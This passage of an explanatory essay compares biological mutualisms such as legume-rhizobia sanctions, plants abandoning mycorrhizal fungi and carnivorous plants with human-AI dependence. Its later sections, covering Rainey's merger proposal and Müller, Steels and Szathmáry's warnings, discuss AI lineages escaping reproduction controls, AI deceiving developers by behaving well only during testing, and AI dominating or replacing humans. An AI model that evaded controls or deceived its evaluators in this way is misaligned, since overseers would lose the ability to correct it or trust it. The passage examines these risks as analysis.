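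There is little direct evidence on how often this happens in nature. *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms* (Rubin and Moreau, 2016) compared three ant species that depend on plants with four related species that don't, and found that the dependent ants' genomes evolved faster. This doesn't contradict the Red King effect, because it doesn't show how ants and plants divide the benefits. In the University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002), Bergstrom said he didn't expect natural selection to favour slow evolution, and that the importance of the effect was still unknown.

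In their chapter on the effect, Bergstrom and Lachmann explain the slow species' advantage as a form of commitment, arguing that slow evolution "ties the hands" of a species, so its partner has to adjust. A law that takes years to change might similarly force an AI company to adapt, since the company can redesign its product in months. But this works only while the company still needs what the law protects, such as access to a country's customers. When Veller and colleagues modelled purely antagonistic relationships, where one side's gain is the other's loss, faster evolution was an advantage. Being slow could therefore help humans while AI companies need them and hurt humans once the companies don't. Owning the buildings and machines that house AI wouldn't guarantee humans control or a net benefit either, just as being the host didn't guarantee control in the simulation or a net gain in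 Lynch and colleagues' model.

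## Plants that find another source of nutrients

An insect that loses its symbiont usually needs another microbe to do the same work, but plants have more alternatives. Some take up nutrients that farmers spread on the soil, and others have evolved to catch insects or tap the roots of their neighbours. These plants are a closer analogy than mitochondria or aphids for a future in which AI no longer needs what humans supply.

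Legumes, such as clover, soybeans and peas, house bacteria called rhizobia in small root swellings called nodules. Rhizobia fix nitrogen, meaning they turn nitrogen gas into a form plants can use, and the plant feeds them carbon in return. Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi grow into the roots of most land plants. These fungi spread fine threads through the soil and supply the plant with phosphorus, along with some nitrogen and water, in exchange for carbon.

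A partnership can get worse while both sides stay in it, or it can end. Clover growing in fertilised soil still forms nodules, but its rhizobia have become less useful. Some other plants have stopped hosting mycorrhizal fungi.

### How legumes penalise poor partners

One legume may house several strains of rhizobia at once, so selfish strains can outcompete helpful ones, as in Lynch and colleagues' model. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that a bacterium could use to grow, and if every strain saved that energy, the plant would get almost no nitrogen.

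Plants could prevent this by favouring better partners when an association forms (partner choice) or by cutting rewards to a partner that contributes little (sanctions). Legumes don't reliably keep poor strains out of their roots, but there is good evidence that they sanction those strains afterwards.

In experiments on soybeans, researchers cut nitrogen fixation to roughly 1 percent of normal by replacing the air around the nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen that contained almost no nitrogen. The treated and untreated nodules contained the same strain, so they differed only in how much nitrogen they delivered. Whether the researchers treated whole plants, half of a plant's roots or single nodules, the rhizobia in treated nodules reproduced about half as much as those in untreated ones. Within two days, the treated nodules were letting in less oxygen, which is probably how the plant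 limited the bacteria. The researchers estimated that the bacteria still had enough nitrogen to multiply, so a nitrogen shortage is unlikely to explain why they reproduced less.

Plants may find it harder to penalise strains that cheat in nature. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions*, a 2007 conference abstract, reports that lupine nodules in the field often contain more than one strain, so a poor strain might escape sanctions by sharing a nodule with a good one. Soybeans also imposed only partial sanctions on nodules that fixed nitrogen at an intermediate rate. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, add that bacteria deprived of nitrogen gas keep spending energy on the nitrogen-fixing reaction, so unlike real cheats, they may save none for themselves.

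### Clover after 33 years of fertiliser

A plant that can take nitrogen straight from the soil needs rhizobia less. Biologists have studied how this affects the rhizobia at the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan, which has six pairs of 25-square-metre plots. Since 1989, one plot in each pair has received about as much nitrogen as a farmer would apply, and the other has received none.

An earlier study collected 63 strains of rhizobia from these plots after 22 years and tested them one at a time on clover. Plants with strains from the fertilised plots had fewer leaves, less biomass and less chlorophyll (summarised in Gordon, Klinger and colleagues, 2016, *Decoupled genomic elements and the evolution of partner quality in nitrogen‐fixing rhizobia*). But giving plants whole soil from the same plots made a much bigger difference than giving them single strains, so worse strains couldn't be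 the only problem.

In *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) looked for the rest of the explanation. In July 2022 they took four soil cores from each of the 12 plots. They mixed the soil with water and added a little of the mixture to pots, each holding one white clover or alsike clover seedling. They gave the plants no nitrogen, so the plants had to rely on rhizobia. Eight weeks later, the plants with soil from fertilised plots had 55 percent less biomass above ground than the other plants.

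DNA from the soil and nodules suggested that the type of *Rhizobium* that dominated the clovers' nodules was about three times rarer in fertilised soil, while other members of the genus had become more common. A survey that counted all *Rhizobium* together would therefore have missed the decline.

The rhizobia that did get into nodules were also worse partners. Their genes for forming nodules and fixing nitrogen are on a symbiosis plasmid, a piece of DNA that is separate from the main chromosome and can pass between bacteria. A low-quality version of this plasmid was over 28 times more common in the nodules of plants that had received soil from fertilised plots.

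Bedwell and colleagues conclude that rarer partners and worse partners each explained roughly half of the lost benefit. In their statistical model, the effect of scarcity on plant size was 0.44 standard deviations and the effect of the poor plasmid was 0.25. That split is closer to two-thirds and one-third, but the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The plasmid's effect also narrowly missed statistical significance in the model, although in a simpler comparison plants were significantly smaller when the poor plasmid dominated their nodules. Most of the effect of scarcity came from plants that formed no nodules.

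In a fertilised field, clover might hardly suffer from having worse rhizobia, because it can use the nitrogen in the soil. The full harm appears when the fertiliser stops. In the bargaining example, a better outside option helped the party that had it, but in Michigan, decades of fertiliser also damaged the partnership that the plants would need without it. A company that replaced human data with a substitute might have the same problem if it later needed people again.

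Nobody knows whether the damage can be reversed. Jennifer Lau, one of the biologists behind the research, raised this question in an interview with the LTER Network, which runs long-term ecological experiments in the United States. Less helpful rhizobia could also leave farmers needing ever more fertiliser, according to the network's article. Bedwell and colleagues think putting the missing bacteria back might help clover, even if those strains were low-quality. But if other rhizobia had crowded them out of the soil, the restored strains could be crowded out again.

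### Conflicting evidence about soil nitrogen

The Michigan study recorded the state of the soil after 33 years, so it can't show how the soil got that way. Plants with plenty of nitrogen may impose weaker sanctions on poor rhizobia. Grasses that use soil nitrogen better than clover may crowd it out, leaving the rhizobia with fewer hosts. Other bacteria may compete better in fertilised soil. Researchers at GEMS, a symbiosis institute at the University of Illinois, are growing plants in soil from the plots to separate the direct effects of nitrogen from those of lower light and fewer legumes.

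Other work suggests that soil nitrogen does little harm. Oono and colleagues describe models by West and colleagues in which soil nitrogen has a negligible effect on how nitrogen fixation evolves. Those models assume that plants with access to soil nitrogen still penalise strains that are only slightly worse than the best, but few experiments have observed this. In a field study by Schmidt, Weese and Lau, different ways of managing crops had little effect on the quality of rhizobia. But the treatments also changed the soil's structure and organic content, which could have hidden an effect of nitrogen.

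In an experiment on soybeans, nitrate (a form of nitrogen that plants can take up directly) shrank good and poor nodules by the same proportion, which would leave the relative penalty for poor performance unchanged. Gordon and colleagues also note that hosts continue to favour better rhizobia when nitrogen is plentiful, at least over short periods.

Oono and colleagues tested two strains of bean rhizobia that differed in a single gene. The ordinary strain stores some of its carbon as PHB, a reserve that helps it survive and reproduce. The other strain can't make PHB and fixes more nitrogen for the energy it uses. The researchers divided each plant's roots between two compartments and put one strain in each.

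| Nitrate in the water | Ordinary strain, nodule weight | Efficient strain, nodule weight | Ordinary strain, PHB per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 mg | 4.3 mg | 0.17 picograms |
| 5 millimolar | 1.6 mg | 1.9 mg | 0.08 picograms |

Without nitrate, the ordinary strain's lower efficiency seemed to lead to smaller nodules, though the evidence was only marginal. With nitrate, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in nodule size, which suggests a weaker penalty for inefficiency. But the ordinary strain also had about half as much PHB in each cell as it did without nitrate, so it gained less from being inefficient. Oono and colleagues couldn't tell which effect would matter more in a field.

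The nitrate experiments lasted weeks, while small advantages had decades to add up in the Michigan plots. Researchers found worse rhizobia there in two rounds of sampling more than a decade apart. This is strong evidence of a decline at this one site, but it doesn't show that weaker sanctions caused it.

### Plants that gave up their fungi

Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018), in *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, looked for partnerships that had ended completely. They counted a loss only if a plant lineage had stopped housing arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi of any kind and had survived.

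They started with a family tree of seed plants and compiled reports on whether each of 3,736 species hosts the fungi. They used a statistical model to estimate how often lineages gain and lose the partnership, then used those rates to infer whether each ancestor probably hosted the fungi. This is a statistical version of the reasoning that showed grain weevils had lost their old symbiont. The model let the rates vary across the tree because some lineages seem much less likely to lose the fungi than others.

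The ancestor of all seed plants almost certainly had the fungi, and most of its descendants have kept them for more than 350 million years. In the model, seed plants lost the fungi independently about 25 times, with a standard deviation of about 8 across 100 versions of the family tree. This count excludes plants that lost only some of these fungi.

Werner and colleagues also recorded 820 species that got nutrients through other root partners, such as nitrogen-fixing bacteria or different kinds of mycorrhizal fungi. Another 109 caught insects, lived as parasites or had cluster roots, which are dense tufts of rootlets that extract scarce phosphorus. The researchers then compared a model in which these alternatives evolved independently of the original fungal partnership with one in which each could affect the chance of gaining or losing the other. The second model fitted the data far better.

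| Has the fungi? | Has an alternative? | What the reconstruction found |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Stable, and the original state of seed plants |
| Yes | Yes | Less stable, often a step towards losing one of them |
| No | Yes | Stable, in some cases for over 200 million years |
| No | No | Unstable, with all cases less than 30 million years old |

Unlike insects, which often keep an old symbiont alongside a new one, plants rarely keep two kinds of mycorrhizal fungi, probably because both supply similar nutrients and feeding both takes a lot of resources.

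### Which came first

The title of Werner and colleagues' paper says that alternatives "drive" the breakdown, but their method gives stronger evidence of an association than of a cause. Their reconstruction is consistent with a plant acquiring an alternative and then needing the fungi less, but also with a plant losing the fungi by accident and surviving only because it soon found an alternative.

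A change in the environment could also have caused plants both to lose their fungi and to evolve a replacement. Cluster roots evolved in soils with extremely little phosphorus, where mycorrhizal fungi don't improve a plant's phosphorus supply. The fungi may have stopped being useful there before the plants had a replacement. Werner and colleagues accept that some losses may have begun with fungi that took more than they gave.

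As with insects and their symbionts, the data cover only survivors. Plants that lost the fungi and found no other source of nutrients may have died out, so the finding that losses last only when plants have an alternative partly reflects which plants survived.

Montero, Freund and Fukushima (2025), in *Convergent losses of arbuscular mycorrhizal symbiosis in carnivorous plants*, used genes to get better evidence on whether plants that take nutrients from prey also host the fungi. Earlier reports were scarce and unreliable, and Montero and colleagues criticise Werner and colleagues for including them in a large dataset. Werner and colleagues had already checked how such errors would affect their result, and it barely changed even when they assumed that a quarter of the reports were wrong.

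Montero and colleagues looked for 75 genes associated with the partnership. Fourteen of the 16 carnivorous genera they examined lacked most of them. The Australian pitcher plant *Cephalotus* was missing 60, while its closest relative in the study, the starfruit, had nearly all of them. When the researchers exposed *Cephalotus* to the fungi, they found no sign of a partnership in its roots.

Lineages differed in whether they lost the fungi or began eating insects first. Sundews belong to a large group in which even the species that don't eat insects lack the genes, so their ancestors must have lost the fungi before they turned to insects. In *Brocchinia reducta*, a relative of the pineapple, carnivory seems to have come first. Carnivory evolved recently in this plant, and 50 of the 75 genes were still detectable. Fungi could enter the plant's roots, but they formed only a few stunted arbuscules,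 the branched structures through which the partners exchange nutrients. In a relative that doesn't eat insects, the arbuscules developed normally.

*Brocchinia* is therefore the better example of an alternative displacing a partner, although a single young lineage is weak evidence. Sundews show that a partnership can end long before this substitute exists. The genes are also hard to recover once lost, so a plant might be unable to partner with the fungi again if its alternative later failed. *Cephalotus* seems to have repurposed one of the old genes, which encodes an enzyme that now helps digest insects.

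The South African plant *Roridula* has kept 67 of the 75 genes and still forms normal arbuscules. It traps insects on sticky hairs but can't digest them. A bug that lives on the plant eats the prey, and the plant absorbs nutrients from the bug's droppings. Montero and colleagues suggest that *Roridula* has kept the fungi because it has to share its catch. If they are right, a plant may keep its old partner when a substitute supplies only part of what it needs.

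Some plants without the fungi, including the cabbage, carnation and sedge families, appear to have no substitute for them. *Helotiales fungi as potential nutritional partners for non-mycorrhizal plants* (Bruyant, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026) puts their ancestors' loss of the fungi at 90 to 122 million years ago, far longer than the 30 million years in Werner and colleagues' reconstruction. Either plants can do without a substitute for much longer than that reconstruction implies, or these families have one that biologists overlooked.

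Bruyant and colleagues identified a possible alternative source of phosphorus in a group of root fungi called Helotiales. They sampled 252 wild plants at seven sites and used machine learning to identify the fungi that best predicted how much phosphorus a plant had accumulated. When they gave two of these fungi to alpine rock cress, a member of the cabbage family, the phosphorus concentration in its shoots rose by 42 to 88 percent. Isotope tracing confirmed that the fungi passed phosphorus to their hosts. But these fungi also live in plants that still have mycorrhizal partners, so they may be a common supplement to the mycorrhizal partnership rather than a replacement that allowed some plants to abandon it.

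### How fragile mutualisms are

Many biologists think that cheats should make mutualisms collapse unless something such as sanctions or partner choice keeps them in check.

The main evidence against the idea that mutualisms are generally fragile is that so many of them are very old. Werner and colleagues classed about 70 percent of their plant species as firmly attached to arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi and only 8 percent as firmly established without them. They also cite studies of bacterial symbionts in which beneficial strains rarely stopped being beneficial. Those that did were more likely to go back to living independently than to become parasites.

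Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, question whether cheating is a constant threat in the first place. In their model, a plant gathers carbon easily and phosphorus less easily, while a fungus does the reverse. Each needs both to grow, and whichever it has less of limits its growth. In each time step they grow by

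plant growth = the smaller of (αX + εY) and (1 − γ)X

fungus growth = the smaller of (1 − ε)Y and (βY + γX)

Here X and Y are the sizes of the plant and the fungus. The plant gives away a share γ of its carbon, and the fungus gives away a share ε of its phosphorus. The plant's ability to gather its own phosphorus is α, and the fungus's ability to gather its own carbon is β, where α and β range from 0 to 1. The table shows the calculation for one step when both partners start at size 1 and the fungus can't gather any carbon (β = 0).

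| Plant's own phosphorus (α) | Carbon given | Phosphorus given | Plant growth | Fungus growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | None | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | None | None | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A plant that depends on the fungus for phosphorus gains nothing at first by cutting the share of carbon it gives from 40 to 30 percent, because phosphorus limits its growth and it already has enough carbon. In the next step, the smaller fungus supplies less phosphorus, so the plant grows by 0.81 instead of 0.86. But a plant that can gather all the phosphorus it needs does best by giving the fungus no carbon, and the fungus then can't grow.

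Grasso and colleagues let the sharing strategies evolve for up to 2,000 generations under 231 combinations of α and β, without sanctions or partner choice. A stable mutualism was possible in 66 percent of the combinations, including every one in which both partners were at most 75 percent self-sufficient. When either partner was 95 to 100 percent self-sufficient, no stable mutualism was possible, and one or both populations died out.

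Some populations died out even when a stable mutualism was possible, depending on their starting conditions. If each partner took resources from the other, individuals that did more damage had an advantage over their rivals, because they weakened a partner that was harming them. The damage then escalated until at least one side went extinct.

The model supports the view that partnerships can survive a good deal of independence. But it pairs each plant with a single fungus, so a fungus that provides little can't benefit from what other fungi provide to the same plant, which is the main problem that sanctions solve. Grasso and colleagues accept that sanctions may still matter in nature. A stable mutualism in their model can also leave one partner with much less than it would ideally get. If the same held for humans and AI, people could keep a place in the economy as long as AI needed them a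 little, but their share of the benefits might be small.

Partnerships can also end without a substitute. *Partner abundance controls mutualism stability*, a study of plants that house ants, found that the partnership was lost 12 times, always in plants that could partner with several kinds of ant. The losses happened where ants were scarce, mostly high in the mountains. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* describes bacteria that depended on each other for amino acids until stress made the exchange a disadvantage. Becoming self-sufficient let them survive, so the end of a mutualism isn't always bad for the organisms that leave it.

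Many mutualisms are very old, which is good evidence that cheats don't usually destroy them, but weaker evidence of how they will cope with a new, easily obtained substitute. Gordon and colleagues report that human activity, including fertiliser production and burning fossil fuels, now accounts for 45 percent of all nitrogen fixed on Earth. Katy Heath, who worked on the Michigan studies, told the Illinois News Bureau that these mutualisms "might go away" once nitrogen is no longer scarce. Industrial fertiliser has existed for little more than a century, too short a time to tell whether any legume will abandon its rhizobia.

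## The proposal that humans and AI could merge into one evolutionary unit

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, has explored the possibility that humans and AI could become so closely joined that natural selection acts on them as one unit. This would be a transition in individuality, in which separate entities become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole. Earlier transitions joined separate genes into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and two kinds of microbe into the complex cells that contain mitochondria.

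Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, called such a transition likely and thought a simple rule could start one. He and Michael Hochberg returned to the idea in *PNAS* in 2025. The opening of their article, which Bownds (2025) reproduces in the blog post *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, presents it as a more speculative question than the safety of today's AI. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, set out three routes to a merger and warned that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), this paper explains how people would recognise a merger rather than predicting one.

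### What the combined unit would need

Evolution by natural selection needs individuals that differ from one another, reproduce, and resemble their parents, and some of the differences must affect how many offspring they leave. For humans and AI to evolve as one unit, the combination would have to meet these conditions. An accountant and her AI software may be useless without each other, but the pair doesn't reproduce. Honeybee colonies do meet the conditions. They differ from one another, successful ones found new colonies, and the new colonies resemble the old because each descends from a single queen.

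Human societies differ and compete too, but Rainey doesn't think they reproduce in this sense. He compares one society expanding and replacing another to grey squirrels displacing red squirrels in Britain.

If the partners are unrelated, as humans and AI would be, the main difficulty is inheritance, because each can multiply without the other. Rainey describes an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell that shows the problem. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria, which together looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 communities furthest from yellow and started 60 new ones by taking two samples of about 100 cells from each of the rest. Some communities were still yellow after 35 rounds. In a comparison group, where the surviving communities were picked at random, the green bacteria had taken over every well because they grew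 faster.

The new communities were often poor copies of the old. Even if half of a community's cells are red, a sample of 100 could easily contain between 40 and 60 red ones. Rainey expected further selection to improve the copying. Suppose that only one in ten of a community's offspring resembles it, and that a mutation raises this to five in ten by changing how red and green cells interact. If every community founded ten others, the ordinary type would leave one good copy per round and the mutant type five. After three rounds, the mutant type's good copies would outnumber the ordinary type's by 125 to 1.

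*Forging an evolutionary individual from separate replicators* (2026) reports that reliable inheritance did evolve in a similar experiment. Researchers gave yeast cells two kinds of plasmid, one with a gene for a red protein and the other with a gene for a green one, and repeatedly selected yellow cells, which made both proteins. At first the offspring seldom resembled their parents. Over 70 rounds of selection, yellow cells came to produce yellow offspring reliably, because the red and green plasmids had fused with each other and with a plasmid that yeast normally carries. The fused plasmids were stable only once mutations had disabled an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA.

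The yeast experiment answers one objection to Rainey's proposal, that humans and AI have no shared inheritance today, by showing that selection on a combination can produce it. In both experiments, though, people outside the combinations chose which ones reproduced. Rainey calls outside conditions with this effect "scaffolding". In nature, a few reeds in a pond might provide it. If a mat of microbes grows around each reed and one mat dies, cells from another can drift over and start a new one, so the mats begin to reproduce. For humans and AI, the scaffolding would have to come from laws, customs or markets.

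### Three routes to a merger

The AI in Rainey's first route never reproduces. It persists, as a large language model does through repeated retraining, and accumulates changes based on data from its users. Such a system could influence which people do well and have children. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), which announces Rainey and Hochberg's article, points out that AI already affects people's choice of partners, careers and access to education. But only the humans would reproduce. Rainey thinks this route, which today's AI broadly fits, could bring a transition closer without completing it.

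In the second route, AI systems have offspring that vary and inherit traits, and humans form partnerships with these lineages. The partners' interests could conflict, so Rainey expects the partnerships to need checks like the sanctions that legumes impose on rhizobia. It might also be hard to say what counts as reproduction when the offspring are partly designed.

The third route passes AI from parents to children. Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to have a personal AI device and parents to copy its contents to their child's device. A person and a device would then produce a new pair that resembled them, without changes to the human genome. Some of this already happens when parents hand down a phone with their apps and subscriptions on it. Rainey suspects that inheritance from one parent would work best, as it does for mitochondria.

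Parents can leave their children hammers as well as AI, and tools have long affected human survival. Rainey accepts this parallel but thinks AI differs because it can learn from its user and respond immediately. He therefore expects humans and AI to adapt to and become dependent on each other much faster than humans and tools like hammers do.

Rainey's rule is simple to state, but selection on the pairs would probably be weak. Differences between families' AI systems would have to last for generations and affect how many children people had. If a company replaced everyone's model overnight, most of the inherited differences would disappear. Rainey also doubts that the copied information could be free of outside influence, and worries that governments or religious groups would use it to steer behaviour towards their own goals, a danger that doesn't depend on humans and AI becoming one unit.

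Selection on families would also be slow. The 35 rounds with red and green bacteria took 70 days. At 25 years per generation, 35 rounds in humans would take 875 years, and 70 rounds, as in the yeast experiment, would take 1,750 years.

### Firms that leave copies

Firms could go through generations much faster than families. They already vary and compete, but they don't normally reproduce, partly because so much of how a firm works depends on what its staff know. Rainey argues that AI could change this. If a firm's AI system held its routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions, someone could copy the system into a new firm with new employees. The new firm would resemble the old one in ways it could pass on in turn.

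A very profitable delivery firm might never let anyone copy its system. Suppose a rival earns less, but each firm that uses its system gives rise to one more every year. After ten years, 1,024 firms would use the rival's system and only one would use the first firm's. Competition would favour whatever gets a system copied, which could be profit or a workforce that follows instructions. An employee who often overrules the system makes the copy less exact. Rainey thinks such firms would probably choose, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the AI's routines.

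This example is closest to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because it relies on ordinary competition and requires no law about children. But it doesn't show that AI would be in charge. If one person owns all 1,024 firms, the owner collects the profits and can stop the copying. The employees would have lost their say to that owner, as in Davidson's account of concentrated power.

The routes differ in what reproduces and in how long a generation takes.

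| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | Does the combination reproduce? | Length of a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | No | No | Does not apply |
| AI lineages | Yes | Only if new humans are reliably joined to new AI | Possibly very short for AI, about 25 years for humans |
| AI passed to children | Yes, when parents copy it | Yes | About 25 years |
| Copied firms | Yes, when someone copies it | Yes | The time it takes to set up a firm |

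### Why creating AI might not protect humans

In earlier transitions, the parts of the new unit lost much of their independence. Genes on a chromosome no longer copy themselves separately, and cells in an animal's body can't reproduce freely. The two microbes that formed complex cells fared unequally. The host gave rise to the nucleus, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes.

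Rainey argues that control goes to the partner best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information, whether or not it started the relationship. Humans made AI, but if selection began to act on the two together, he writes, the "autogenic origin of AI would confer no protection", where autogenic means that AI arose from within the human lineage.

Some cancers show that a lineage can come to harm the organism it came from. Most cancers die with their host, but a few have survived by spreading from one animal to another. Rainey gives examples of these transmissible cancers from dogs, Tasmanian devils and bivalves, the group that includes clams and mussels. Each began as an animal's own cells, escaped the controls that normally restrain growth, and became a separate lineage that evolves at its hosts' expense. The dog cancer has long outlived the animal it began in.

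A lineage that escapes control doesn't always stay hostile. In experiments with microbes, mutants that exploited simple groups of cells could, under the right ecological conditions, give rise to new groups. Rainey uses this to argue that the outcome is open. Cancer cells come from the body they harm, which shows that AI's human origin wouldn't guarantee its cooperation, but we can't use this comparison to estimate how likely a hostile AI lineage is.

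Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry consider that danger serious and possibly near. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their argument, published in *PNAS* in April 2026. AI and people use some of the same resources, so AI that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert resources people need to survive. Unless controls on its reproduction were perfect, they would favour any system that evaded them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. AI wouldn't need to be cleverer than people to cause harm, since even the rabies virus can manipulate the mammals it infects. Szathmáry, who co-wrote a standard book on major evolutionary transitions, warns of a new transition in which AI replaces humans or at least dominates them.

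Hochberg is less worried about a merger. In the announcement from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, he calls it "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many earlier transitions reduced the autonomy of the parts involved but led to more complex and stable forms of life. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that he and Rainey want people to steer the process towards cooperation while keeping human agency.

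Hochberg may be right that the merged unit would be stable, but stability is a poor measure of how the people in it would fare, because people, unlike mitochondria, have plans and wishes. Rainey once considered human groups becoming like beehives, with a single line of people doing all the reproducing. He thought this extremely unlikely, but wrote that people alive today would find it "truly horrific", even though beehives are a great evolutionary success.

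Merging with AI into one evolutionary unit might not make people part of a larger mind either. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) distinguishes being one unit of evolution from being one thinker, and asks what further organisation a combination of humans and AI would need to become a single thinker.

### Who is the host?

The comparison with mitochondria puts AI in the place of the nucleus, but it could just as well put AI in the place of the mitochondria. AI runs in data centres that people built, on electricity that people supply, and under human laws. If society is the host and AI is the symbiont, we would expect from the biology that AI loses autonomy. In some respects it has little to lose, because it has depended on people from the start, whereas the bacterium *Buchnera* took millions of years to become that dependent on aphids.

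Rainey and Hochberg are concerned that humans would lose autonomy if AI coordinated the merged unit. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology describes a future in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the information centre.

In the ancestor of complex cells, the host cell also came to coordinate the cell living inside it. With AI, society might go on housing AI in its buildings while AI increasingly organised society, so being the host gives humans little assurance of staying in control. Even in the simulation by von der Dunk and colleagues, the host didn't always end up in control.

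At present, humans control both their own reproduction and that of AI systems. People can have children without AI, while AI developers decide which systems to train, copy and retire. By this measure humans are closer to the nucleus than to the mitochondrion, although most people have no part in the developers' decisions. Humans' position would weaken if AI systems came to decide which AI systems to build, which firms to found and whom to employ. This could happen even if people still owned every data centre.

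Other researchers think humans may already be parts of a larger unit. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a collection that includes Rainey's 2023 paper, describes two such proposals. Carmel speculates that whole societies are gradually becoming crude organisms. Andersson and Czárán propose that a closed group of humans and its distinctive culture form a unit, and that such units appeared more than 500,000 years ago. If either proposal is right, AI would be joining a larger unit that already contained humans, and people would have been less independent to begin with than the comparison with free-living bacteria suggests. Rainey's objection that societies don't have offspring counts strongly against Carmel's proposal, but less against Andersson and Czárán's if small groups sometimes split into two that share a culture.

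### How far the comparison holds

Symbionts lost genes for things their hosts supplied, and people may similarly stop practising and teaching skills that AI supplies. However, people can relearn a skill as long as teachers or good records remain.

Control could also pass to whichever partner coordinates the work. The amoeba *Paulinella* gained some control over the bacterium inside it by performing steps that the bacterium could no longer carry out. If a hospital's AI system held the only usable record of how to schedule staff, operating theatres and patients, the hospital would have trouble overruling or replacing it. The surgeons would be as necessary as before but would have less influence over when and how they worked.

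A large difference from aphids and their *Buchnera* bacteria is that humans and AI don't reproduce together. If an aphid dies without offspring, its *Buchnera* die too, so bacteria that harm their aphid usually harm themselves. An AI company, by contrast, can lose one group of customers and find another. The lack of shared reproduction counts against the prediction of a merger, but it isn't entirely good for humans, because shared reproduction can also make a symbiont helpful.

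AI also changes largely by design, whereas symbionts change through mutation and selection. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and they therefore reject the argument that AI must evolve the selfish drives of wild animals. Boudry's *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs?* compares AI development to dog breeding. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and developers can select AI for helpfulness in the same way.

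Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a different lesson from breeding. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains, breeders selected animals for traits that didn't weaken human control over their reproduction, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive them and escape. In practice, developers also select for obedience. The result will depend partly on whether their tests can distinguish an obedient system from one that only behaves well during testing.

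Boudry accepts that AI could become very dangerous if people let it "go feral" and evolve through unrestrained competition. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) report in *Reply to Boudry* that he agrees with them about the size of the threat but thinks they exaggerate how close it is. They answer that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay precautions against serious or irreversible harm.

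But deliberate design doesn't necessarily favour humans. In an afternoon, an engineer can remove the step at which a person approves a decision, while a symbiont may take thousands of generations to lose a gene. People could also restore the step quickly, provided they still had the authority to do so.

Humans can also foresee a loss of control and legislate against it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want absolute, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. The abstract of their April article, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control AI's reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find this distinction useful but too vague to enforce. They want regulators to use measurable thresholds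 to assess how far each deployment can evolve. Without such thresholds, a company could say it was still in control, and a regulator would have no agreed way to check.

There may be little time to develop such rules. Science Media Centre Spain's *A Spanish study published in Nature reimagines the origin of our cells* describes evidence that complex cells took hundreds of thousands of years to form. AI, by contrast, has spread through offices and schools within a few years. Human genes will barely change in that time, so if people lose autonomy soon, it will be through changes in habits, training, contracts and law.

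Even if all these differences disappeared and humans became like mitochondria, the rest of the unit would still need them. Animals whose mitochondria fail usually die, so natural selection keeps mitochondria working. If a human–AI unit relied on people for reproduction and energy, units that let their people starve would not last either. People's place in the unit would therefore be secure, though they might have very little freedom.

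Kulveit and colleagues fear a future in which people don't have even that. If AI systems and the institutions that use them no longer needed human work, people would be more like *Nardonella*, the symbiont that the ancestors of grain weevils lost after acquiring another bacterium. A future in which humans become like mitochondria assumes that they supply something the AI side can't get elsewhere. Factories and power stations that ran without people would remove much of the need for human energy and labour, and AI doesn't need human children to make more AI.

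## Human writing, data and feedback as inputs to AI

AI might go on needing some things from people, such as their writing, which language models learn from. By late 2026, developers had at least a partial substitute for every kind of data that people supply, but OpenAI and Anthropic were still using human data of every kind.

### What developers take from people

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European law, lists web pages, archives from partner organisations, users' chats and synthetic data, which AI models generated. The text came to more than 10 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists similar sources, plus physical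 texts that the company acquired. Neither company gives proportions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the text was written by people.

Developers can have a large model write new text from a prompt or a smaller model rephrase existing pages, for instance by turning an article into questions and answers. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that rephrasing produces more varied text and costs less.

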